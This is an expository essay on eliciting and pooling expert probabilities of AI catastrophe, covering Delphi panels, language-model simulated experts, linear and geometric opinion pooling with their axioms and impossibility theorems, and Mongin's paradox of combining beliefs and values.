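The published percentages are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them a lot, as the 90% estimate does among the five advisers. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts' typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm. The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, more than about any other part of the scale, and three rounds of feedback did not resolve this.

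On other questions the panel came closer to agreement. Most of the experts considered the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. Saeri and colleagues regard the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely moral, because they depend on how much blame one assigns to distant causes. Neither more data nor a fourth round would settle them.

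### Breaking a risk into smaller questions

An expert who doesn't know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe may still know how often ransomware gangs get past a company's defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each risk into parts that people can estimate separately. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

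Multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors, so an expert who overestimates the effect of AI on each of the four parts by a factor of two will overestimate the total by a factor of 16. To represent this uncertainty, the method uses each expert's ranges as well as their best guesses. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The resulting spread of possible totals preserves the disagreement between experts.

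*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to model nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts followed the IDEA protocol for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That model alone could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, all with ranges and reasons. For the other eight models, the researchers used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values.

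The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and quantities have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities grew as the experts considered more capable AI. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some evidently took their colleagues' views as a reason for doubt much more than others did.

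For now, the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models also cover familiar crimes with years of data. Someone could split a loss of control over AI into steps in the same way, but most of those steps would have no record of past cases.

### Language models as panellists

Software might cover more models than the nine experts, who managed only one in nine. Lorenz and Fritz tested it as a substitute by setting up panels of five simulated experts, all running on the same language model but with different instructions. One copy answered as a malware analyst, for instance, and another as a compliance officer. A further copy wrote the summaries between rounds.

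Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity test and asked a panel to estimate it from the scores of other systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the estimates were wrong by about five or six percentage points on average. When the names of the systems and the test were also hidden, the estimates were little better than noise, so the good results depended on the language models' prior information about the systems. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges contained between 39% and 80% of the true scores, depending on the test.

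They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the malware puzzles, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by five percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse for quantities and for the distant future. The two language models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. A forecast of AI catastrophe resembles the ice-sheet question more than it resembles the hidden test scores.

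The simulated experts' answers also varied less than their job titles would suggest. In one of the studies, after reading the summary, different "experts" running on the same model differed by only half a percentage point on average, while the same "expert" running on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five simulated experts on the same model are therefore closer to one person answering five times than to five people, and their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging certainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

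Some of the companies affected by a decision about advanced AI also train the language models, so they could influence the models' answers. Even if a company doesn't try to do this, its models were trained on the same published arguments that divide the human experts.

### Recruitment and wording

The experts in these studies are volunteers, not a random sample of their fields. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their own database and through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that self-selection may have raised the estimates, and that asking experts only about their own specialities could have raised them further. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% estimate, but this reflects only the variation among those who answered, not how they might differ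 from those who didn't. People could also use self-selection to bias a panel deliberately.

Small differences in wording can change the answers too. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same briefing to panels of simulated experts, most of them multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, although the question was about those who pay. Once the question made this explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Human experts make similar mistakes. The organisers of the malware workshop had to discard the answers of two of the nine participants because they had misread the question.

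The format of the answer also matters when probabilities are very small. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower chances of human extinction when it asked for odds, with other rare events as a guide, than when it asked for a percentage. Someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% because it looks like the smallest normal percentage, but might write one in a million when asked for odds. A survey that asks only for percentages could therefore make the public appear much more worried than it is.

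Researchers can also misread their own questions. In 2025, the institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's first report mistakenly presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected it after readers pointed out the error. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. The experts' answers are still useful as predictions of what the panel will think, but readers can't infer from them how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

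## Combining many probabilities into one

After a Delphi or IDEA exercise, the organisers usually still have several different estimates and need a formula to combine them into a single *p*, which statisticians call opinion pooling. In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) classify the formulas that had been proposed by then. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) conclude that no single formula suits every purpose.

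### Five formulas and one set of estimates

The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary mean, which is 23.2% for the five advisers. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the linear pool as the most common method.

The geometric pool works with odds, and multiplies where the linear pool adds. Each probability *p* becomes odds of *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and the group's odds are:

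o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

Dividing *o* by 1 + *o* turns the result back into a probability. The advisers' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000012, and the fifth root of that is 0.065. Odds of 0.065 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.1%.

The median is the middle estimate. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, which here are 1%, 5% and 20%. Extremising pushes a pooled estimate away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1.

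| Formula | Pooled estimate | Course with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | Pause |
| Mean of the middle three | 8.7% | Proceed |
| Mean, extremised with *a* = 2 | 8.4% | Proceed |
| Geometric pool | 6.1% | Proceed |
| Median | 5% | Proceed |
| Geometric pool, extremised with *a* = 2 | 0.4% | Proceed |

Only the plain mean supports pausing, and only because of the adviser at 90%, who contributes 18 of the 23.2 percentage points. The other four advisers have a mean of 6.5%. The geometric pool is much more sensitive to very low estimates. Moving one estimate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the pooled probability about as much as moving one from 50% to 9%, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes it zero unless someone else is certain of a catastrophe. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave an estimate of exactly zero.

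### What a formula should do

An adviser who wants to pause could argue for the mean. Statisticians avoid choosing a formula by its result by starting from general requirements, or axioms, and asking which formulas meet them.

One axiom is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. In symbols, for each event *A* there is a function D such that

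P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).

Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for using a formula whose result for one event doesn't depend on which other events are on the agenda. The group can deal with one event at a time, and nobody can change its estimate for an AI catastrophe by adding a question about pandemics. McConway proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, any such formula must be a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the members' estimates.

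Other formulas, such as the median, can produce group probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between a catastrophe before 2050, a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100, and no catastrophe by 2100. The first gives 60%, 20% and 20%, the second 20%, 60% and 20%, and the third 20%, 20% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 20%, so the group's probabilities add up to only 60%.

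Giving specialists more weight in their own fields causes a similar problem. Suppose an AI researcher puts an AI catastrophe at 20%, a pandemic at 1% and neither at 79%, while a virologist gives 1%, 20% and 79%. If the group adopts each specialist's estimate for their own field and the 79% they agree on, its probabilities add up to 119%. A linear pool therefore has to keep each person's weight the same on every question.

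McConway's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and the median and the geometric pool of the five advisers' estimates are both consistent in that case. But a group deciding about AI will soon want to know when a catastrophe might happen and what would cause it, and those questions involve more than two outcomes.

### Learning before or after pooling

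Another axiom, external Bayesianity, concerns new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies a person's odds by the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the event is going to happen and how likely it is otherwise. External Bayesianity requires that the group get the same answer whether its members revise their estimates and then pool them, or pool them and then revise the result. If *L* stands for the evidence and a superscript for revising on it, the requirement is

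pool(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = pool(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ.

Suppose an AI system passes a safety test that a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as one that will cause a catastrophe. Every adviser then divides their odds of catastrophe by ten.

| | Mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers revise, then pool | 10.1% | 0.65% |
| Advisers pool, then revise | 2.9% | 0.65% |

With the mean, the group pauses if the advisers hear about the test before pooling and proceeds if they hear about it afterwards. Dietrich and List point out that someone who controls the release of information could exploit this. The geometric pool gives the same answer either way, because dividing everyone's odds by ten also divides the geometric mean of those odds by ten.

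*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows that a group that averages its members' probabilities can even accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Half of a company's board thinks that an anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half thinks the reverse. A stockbroker sells the board a $20,000 bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the bet has an expected profit of about $560. The anvil factory then fails, and the stockbroker offers an $18,000 bet that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board accepts, because its average probability for that is 1/2. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds.

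If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the board the opposite bet on balloons at the same price, and the board would have accepted that too. A member betting alone would have refused one of these follow-up bets, so could not have been certain to lose.

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, only the geometric pool meets this requirement. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) later described the whole family of formulas that meet it.

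The guarantee assumes that members agree about what the evidence means, even if they started from different probabilities, but people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about the evidence too. An optimist may find a passed safety test strongly reassuring, while a pessimist may think a deceptive system would have passed it too. If they revise their odds by different amounts, the group has no single *L* to apply after pooling.

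### Agreed independence

Another axiom is that if every member considers two events A and B independent, meaning that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), the group should too.

Suppose two safeguards stand between an AI system and a catastrophe. An optimist thinks each has a 10% chance of failing, a pessimist thinks each has a 90% chance, and both consider the failures independent. The optimist therefore puts the chance that both fail at 1%, and the pessimist puts it at 81%. The linear pool gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing, but it gives a 41% chance that both fail, rather than the 25% that would follow if the failures were independent.

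The 41% is reasonable. If one of these two people is right and the group doesn't know which, the failure of the first safeguard is evidence that the pessimist is right, and so that the second will fail too. The geometric pool gives 25% here, but in other cases it doesn't preserve independence that both people agree on, for example when the group splits "both safeguards hold" into finer outcomes about which the two disagree. According to Dietrich and List, every linear or geometric pool fails to preserve agreed independence in some cases, unless it gives one person all the weight. They also doubt that a group should always want to preserve it, since two events can be independent in everyone's estimates by accident.

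### Why no formula meets every requirement

In another paper of 1984, Genest showed that two appealing axioms together force a group to ignore all opinions but one. For the axioms about single events and about learning, the reason is fairly simple. McConway's theorem leaves only linear pools. When a group with a linear pool learns that *A* has happened, each member's revised estimate counts with a new weight:

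wᵢPᵢ(A) / (w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A))

If the group pools its estimates first and then updates on *A*, members who expected *A* gain influence and members who didn't lose some. If members update their own estimates first and then pool, the old weights still apply. The two procedures are guaranteed to give the same result only if one member has all the weight. In the safety-test example, pooling first cuts the weight of the adviser at 90% from 20% to about 5%, because that adviser considered a pass unlikely.

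A group that prefers the mean could therefore pool its members' probabilities once, at the start, and afterwards revise only the pooled probabilities. The group would be consistent, and members whose predictions came true would gradually gain weight. But it would need each member's probabilities for all the evidence that might turn up, which nobody has for AI.

The geometric pool fails the axiom about single events because its result can depend on how the group divides up the outcomes. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg stress that the pool is defined only relative to such a division. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8%, but for opposite reasons.

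| | Catastrophe | Safety methods work | AI never becomes powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Adviser B | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Geometric pool | 23% | 38.5% | 38.5% |

If the group distinguishes only between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 8% and the group proceeds. If it splits "no catastrophe" into two safe outcomes, the pooled probability rises to 23% and the group pauses, although neither adviser's estimate is above 8%. The pooling method multiplies the advisers' two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The advisers disagree so much about the two safe outcomes that the square roots for both are small, so scaling gives catastrophe a larger share. The 23% is somewhat reasonable, because each adviser thinks that the other's reason for optimism is almost certainly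 wrong. But a facilitator could change the group's decision by choosing how to divide the outcomes.

Russell and colleagues prove that the trouble extends beyond these two formulas. No formula can treat all members alike, treat all outcomes alike, accept every probability on which the members agree, and give the same result whether learning comes before or after pooling. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The group has to accept the agreed 2/7 for the third outcome and, by symmetry, give the other two 5/14 each. If everyone then learns that the first outcome has not happened, the group's probabilities for the remaining two become 5/9 and 4/9. But one member now gives those two outcomes 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so pooling after learning must, by symmetry, give each 1/2, which contradicts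 the 5/9 and 4/9.

### Shared and private evidence

Which axiom to give up depends partly on where the members' estimates come from. If everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently, Dietrich and List favour the geometric pool. If each person has private evidence, the group should not adopt a number just because everyone agrees on it. Suppose three climate scientists each start from a much lower probability and reach 90% using separate data. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more than 90% sure.

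The multiplicative pool is designed for this situation. If *s* is the odds that everyone started from before looking at their private evidence, the group's odds are

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / s^(n − 1).

If the starting probability is 50%, *s* is 1 and the three scientists' combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. This is the same as extremising their geometric pool with *a* = 3. A smaller *a* is a rough compromise when people's evidence partly overlaps.

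Extremising in this way assumes a starting probability of 50%, which makes little sense for a catastrophe. The multiplicative pool of the five advisers' estimates depends heavily on the starting probability.

| Shared starting probability | Multiplicative pool of the five advisers |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 99.1% |

If all five started at 1%, the adviser at 90% must have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 891, while the adviser at 0.1% saw evidence that only divided them by about ten. Pushing the pooled estimate further below 50% would then move it in the wrong direction. Advisers on AI risk rarely report a starting probability, and much of their evidence consists of the same published arguments. Employees of AI companies may know things that others don't, but that doesn't justify treating all five advisers as independent sources.

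A coin example from Pettigrew and Weisberg shows how the linear and geometric pools treat private evidence. Two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, which strongly suggests that the coin is close to fair. The linear pool of their opinions has two peaks, around 70% and 30% heads, as though one person were right and the other wrong. The geometric pool is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it correctly favors a nearly fair coin but reflects only half of their combined evidence.

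People who combine their views one conversation at a time can also get different results depending on whom they meet first. If the adviser at 5% averages estimates with the adviser at 20% and then with the one at 90%, the result is 51%, but in the opposite order it is 34%. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that only one standard rule, "upco", prevents the order from mattering when the new opinion also changes a person's views on other matters. Upco multiplies the two people's odds, so a voter who gives a candidate a 40% chance and reads a columnist who gives 80% would move to about 73%. It is the multiplicative pool with a starting probability of 50%, so it is no more suitable for rare catastrophes than extremising is.

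### Six steps to catastrophe

Some forecasters split the route to an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen, and multiply their probabilities. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, the first step is that people can build sufficiently capable AI, and the last is that the AI's seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, at 10%, and a pessimist puts it at 99%. The optimist's overall probability of catastrophe is then one in a million, and the pessimist's is 94%.

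| | Mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the two totals | 47% | 0.4% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 21% |

The 47% is right if one of the two people has the right model of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. If the first step happens, the pessimist's model becomes much more credible, because the pessimist gave that step a 99% chance and the optimist gave it only 10%. The chance of catastrophe then rises to 86%.

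The 0.4% comes from treating both totals as summaries of evidence that deserve equal weight. The optimist's odds of a million to one against a catastrophe are far more extreme than the pessimist's 16 to 1 in favour, so they affect the result more, and the pooled probability is close to the optimist's.

Pooling step by step reverses the order, so the geometric pool now gives a higher total than the mean. The mean for each step is 54.5%, and six such steps give only 2.6%, as if a new coin toss decided at every step which person was right. The geometric pool gives the pessimist more influence at each step, because the pessimist's odds of 99 to 1 in favour are more extreme than the optimist's 9 to 1 against. The optimist's six estimates are fairly cautious individually and become a very confident total only when multiplied.

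Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, discuss a "premise-based" approach, in which a group first pools its probabilities for basic events and then derives the rest from them. This makes sense if the members have real knowledge about each step, for example if one understands computer hardware and another understands regulation. It makes less sense here because the optimist gives a lower probability for every step, which suggests a general difference in outlook.

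When two people disagree this much, the mean of their totals seems more reasonable to me than the geometric pool, because I find it hard to believe that the optimist has million-to-one evidence. The optimist may have overlooked that whatever makes one step happen could also make the others more likely. But weighting the two people equally is also an assumption, and the resulting 47% is barely more than half of the pessimist's estimate.

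### The dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*

The same choice between averages led to a public argument in 2022. The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk. An entry called *Dissolving AI Risk* built thousands of synthetic forecasts from survey answers to Carlsmith's six questions. Each forecast was the product of six answers, one picked at random for each question, usually from different people. The geometric pool of the results was 1.6% and the mean was 9.65%.

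The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, but its author argued that this average doesn't show how widely the possible levels of risk vary. A third of the synthetic forecasts were below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%, so the risk is probably low but might be very high.

One critic used this distribution to argue against the headline figure of 1.6%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

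Another critic made the point with a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. The mean chance is 25%, which gives an average gain of $5. The geometric pool is about 9%, which gives an average loss of about $11. Over many such bets, the average result would approach the $5 gain calculated from the mean.

The author replied that a single number was a poor guide to action anyway, and compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% annual risk of fire. Suppose the owner learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. It is then very useful to find out who did the wiring, because the owner can skip expensive insurance if the house is safe, and should rewire it or move out if it is dangerous.

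That is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. It doesn't justify using the 1.6% for a group that must decide before the research is finished, because the owner who can't identify the electrician still has to insure against the average risk. The distribution can also mislead. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or of 9.9% or 10.1%, and the difference matters only if someone can find out which case is real or do something about it.

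Defenders of the geometric pool argued more convincingly that the survey answers were several people's estimates of the same thing rather than possible worlds, and that averaging the odds may be a sensible way to reduce their errors. One participant suggested using both averages, with the geometric pool combining people's estimates of each quantity and the mean applied over the remaining uncertainty. This still requires judging whether two respondents disagree because of noise or because they have incompatible theories.

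Mixing answers from different people also lowered the results. When the author kept each respondent's six answers together, the geometric pool rose from 1.6% to about 2.3% and the mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. People who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to others, and the random mixing broke up those combinations. The author thought the difference was too small to overturn the argument, given how uncertain everything else was. But it could change the policy of a group with a 10% threshold, because the mean moves from below 10% to above it.

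Other critics objected to the six-step model itself. Because every step has to happen for disaster to occur, a respondent who is too cautious about giving high probabilities will produce too low an overall probability. A model with several routes to disaster, any one of which is enough, would have the opposite bias. No pooling formula can correct for routes that the question leaves out.

### Which formula forecasts best

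Combining forecasts generally improves accuracy. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and found that the improvement can be substantial, and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complicated ones. The median also did well in the 2022 tournament. Supporters of the geometric pool cite two large comparisons in which it beat both the mean and the median, and some recommend it as the default method.

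The best way to combine forecasts can depend on how they are scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each scoring rule with the pool that gives the best guaranteed result under it. That pool is linear for a score based on squared error and geometric for a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened.

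Most of this evidence comes from questions where the choice of formula hardly matters. If three experts give 30%, 50% and 70%, the mean, the median and the geometric pool are all 50%. The results diverge when estimates differ by factors of hundreds and most are close to zero, as with estimates of AI catastrophes, and few questions of that kind have been resolved.

Even a perfect scoring rule would need many comparable cases. In 20 cases, we would expect about one catastrophe if the geometric pool's 6.1% were right and about five if the mean's 23.2% were. Advanced AI offers only one case. If everyone dies, nobody can score the forecasts, and if no catastrophe occurs, the lowest estimate will get the best score even if it was unreasonable.

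The group could instead choose a formula because it is fair. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified this way, as a representation of the members' opinions, but not as the best use of their evidence. Members don't have to believe the result to accept it. The adviser at 0.1% can still think the risk is tiny and accept that the group will act on 23.2%. It is easier to ask this of the advisers if they agree on the formula before they see one another's estimates, because afterwards each will know which formula leads to the policy they want.

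## Combining probabilities and values: Mongin's paradox

A pooled probability settles the policy only if the members also agree about how good or bad each outcome would be. The five advisers do, but most groups disagree about both probabilities and values. Such a group might reasonably want to be coherent, which here means maximising expected utility with one set of probabilities and one set of values, as a sensible person would. It might also want to satisfy the Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin's paradox, a result proved by the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, is that a group with enough disagreement can't do both unless one member dictates its beliefs or its values.

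### Harsanyi's theorem

The two demands are compatible when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied groups whose members all face the same known risks and all maximise expected utility. He proved that if the group also maximises expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

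(One can add a constant, which never affects a choice.)

The proof starts from the list of expected utilities that an option gives to the members. If two options have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's valuation can therefore depend only on the list. If a fair coin chooses between two options, each member values the toss exactly halfway between them, and so does the group, because it also maximises expected utility. The same reasoning applies to lotteries with any odds, so the group's valuation must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

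Suppose two people agree that *p* is 20%, but one values life with safe AI at 1, the same as ordinary life, and the other values it at 2. The first would pause and the second would proceed. If the group weights their values equally, it values life with safe AI at 1.5. Proceeding is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and pausing is worth 0.9, so the group proceeds.

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, which determine how much each person counts. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, describe two objections by the economist Amartya Sen. First, the weights could change whenever the members' utilities changed, which is not what utilitarians have in mind. Second, the utilities in the theorem describe a person's attitude to risk, not necessarily their welfare. Mongin later proved versions of the theorem in which the weights stay fixed.

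### A race that both sides want

In an invented example, two blocs of countries can either race to build advanced AI or pause together. Each bloc values winning at +1, losing at −5 and a pause at 0, and each gives itself a 90% chance of winning. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4 from racing, compared with 0 from a pause. The values +1, −5 and 0 come from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), which makes the same point with a duel between two gentlemen.

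| | Value if A wins | Value if B wins | Chance that A wins | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | +1 | −5 | 90% | +0.4 |
| Bloc B | −5 | +1 | 10% | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | −2 | −2 | 50% | −2 |

Both blocs want to race, so the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer racing. But a group that averages their beliefs and values finds racing much worse than pausing. This result doesn't depend on which bloc the group thinks is ahead, because whoever wins, one bloc gains 1 and the other loses 5. Racing appeals to both blocs only because the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 180%.

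Giving one bloc somewhat more weight than the other would not change this. A's victory is good for the group only if A's values have more than five-sixths of the weight, and the same goes for B. If each bloc's values have less than five-sixths, racing is worse than a pause whatever one believes about who would win.

### The impossibility theorems

Averaging is only one way to combine beliefs and values, and another rule might have avoided the clash. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that no reasonable rule of this kind can. They set four conditions:

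1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If the members agree on their probabilities, the group adopts them.
4. The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

The only rules that meet all four take the group's probabilities from a single member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, did not require beliefs and values to be combined separately. He assumed that the group, like its members, meets standards of rationality that amount to maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities, and that the group's preferences satisfy the Pareto principle. The theorem also has technical conditions, roughly that the members' beliefs and values differ enough from one another.

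The weak version of the principle applies only when every member strictly prefers one option to another, and it leads to a dictatorship, in which the group's probabilities or values are those of one member. No rule satisfies the strong version, which also applies when some members prefer one option and the rest are indifferent.

The reason is easiest to see with bets that matter to only one side. Suppose a donor will restore a cathedral that only bloc A cares about, either if A wins the race or if a fair coin lands heads. A prefers the bet on its own victory, because it gives that a 90% chance, and B is indifferent. By the strong version, the group must prefer that bet too, so it must think that A has a better than even chance of winning. The donor then makes the same offer for a museum that only B cares about, and the same reasoning requires the group to think that B has a better than even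 chance. No set of probabilities allows both. (The argument assumes that each bloc would enjoy its building equally whoever won the race.)

With the weak version, the donor can add a tiny gift for the indifferent bloc to each bet, and the clash returns unless the group gives one bloc's values no weight. For example, if the group gives no weight to A's cathedral, it can accept the first bet because of B's gift and use B's probabilities throughout, which makes B the dictator.

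The five advisers avoid the paradox because they share values. If they use the mean of their probabilities, the group's expected utility for any option is the average of the five advisers' expected utilities, so the group prefers whatever they all prefer. Geometric pooling doesn't guarantee this, even when values are the same. Two advisers who both put the risk at 8% would both proceed, but their pooled estimate can be 23%.

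### Spurious unanimity

Many theorists respond to the paradox by keeping the group rational and giving up the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015) gives a more direct reason for doing so in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour, paid for by an international organisation. Some inhabitants want their backward way of life to end, and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in a flood of people and goods. The others love the old ways, and expect the bridge to make life slightly more convenient without upheaval. Everyone wants the bridge, but each camp would oppose it if they shared the other's expectations.

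Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on an option for reasons that contradict one another. He argues that someone deciding on a group's behalf needs a reason drawn from the members' own reasons, and that a bare preference doesn't count as one. If the members' reasons conflict, the decision-maker needs a further principle to choose between them, which the Pareto principle doesn't supply. So the fact that everyone wants the bridge is no argument for building it, though it may still be a good idea.

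People can spuriously agree even when they are all rational. In the standard theory that Mongin uses, two people who have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree on infinitely many pairs of options.

Spurious unanimity can also arise within a single committee deciding whether to proceed with advanced AI. Suppose one member, a gambler, puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% but values life with safe AI at 2. Another, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.1% but thinks a catastrophe caused by AI would be ten times as bad as any other, which gives it a value of −9 on the same scale. Both value pausing at 0.9.

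| | Risk of catastrophe | Life with safe AI | AI catastrophe | Value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 40% | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 | −9 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two | 20% | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.3 |

The committee would vote unanimously to proceed. But the gambler thinks the risk is 40%, and the sceptic would be horrified to take a risk that high.

### The charge of paternalism

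Overruling a unanimous public looks like paternalism. Everyone in Mongin's country wants the bridge and will have to live with it, yet an outsider proposes to disregard their preference because they hold it for the wrong combination of reasons.

Mongin answers that preferring something is different from deciding it. A vote can make a decision legitimate because the citizens took it themselves, whatever their reasons. Voters might unanimously elect a president who is nobody's favourite, because they all vote tactically. Mongin thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but not one serious enough to call democracy into question. On this view, a referendum could oblige the international organisation to build the bridge, although an opinion poll with the same result would be weak evidence of whether the bridge would do any good. Gilboa and colleagues make a similarly limited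 claim about their duel. They argue that society can't justify it by pointing out that both men want to fight, but not that society should stop it.

The harder case is when the public has decided and the combined beliefs and values point the other way. The charge of paternalism seems fair if everyone has heard the others' reasons and still wants to go ahead, but it is much weaker if they haven't. In the race, a mediator would not have to overrule anyone, because each bloc wants to race only if it puts its own chance above five-sixths, or about 83%. If learning of the other's confidence brought each bloc down from 90% to 80%, racing would be worth −0.2 to both, and both would choose the pause. Other people are also at risk, so agreement between the blocs would not amount to everyone's consent.

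### Unanimity that should count

Discarding the Pareto principle altogether would be excessive, since unanimous preferences often have good reasons behind them. Economists who follow the "ex post" approach accept the principle for outcomes, once the uncertainty is resolved, but reject it for choices under uncertainty when people's probabilities differ. They use it to determine the group's values but, as Mongin complains, hardly explain where the group's probabilities should come from.

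Mongin finds spurious unanimity even where nobody is uncertain. If everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and help the poor, cynics who want only the first effect and sentimentalists who want only the second may both support it. This objection seems too broad, because it would also apply to many ordinary political compromises, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, make a more useful distinction. People who trade because their tastes differ can both be right, since tastes cannot be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be making a mistake.

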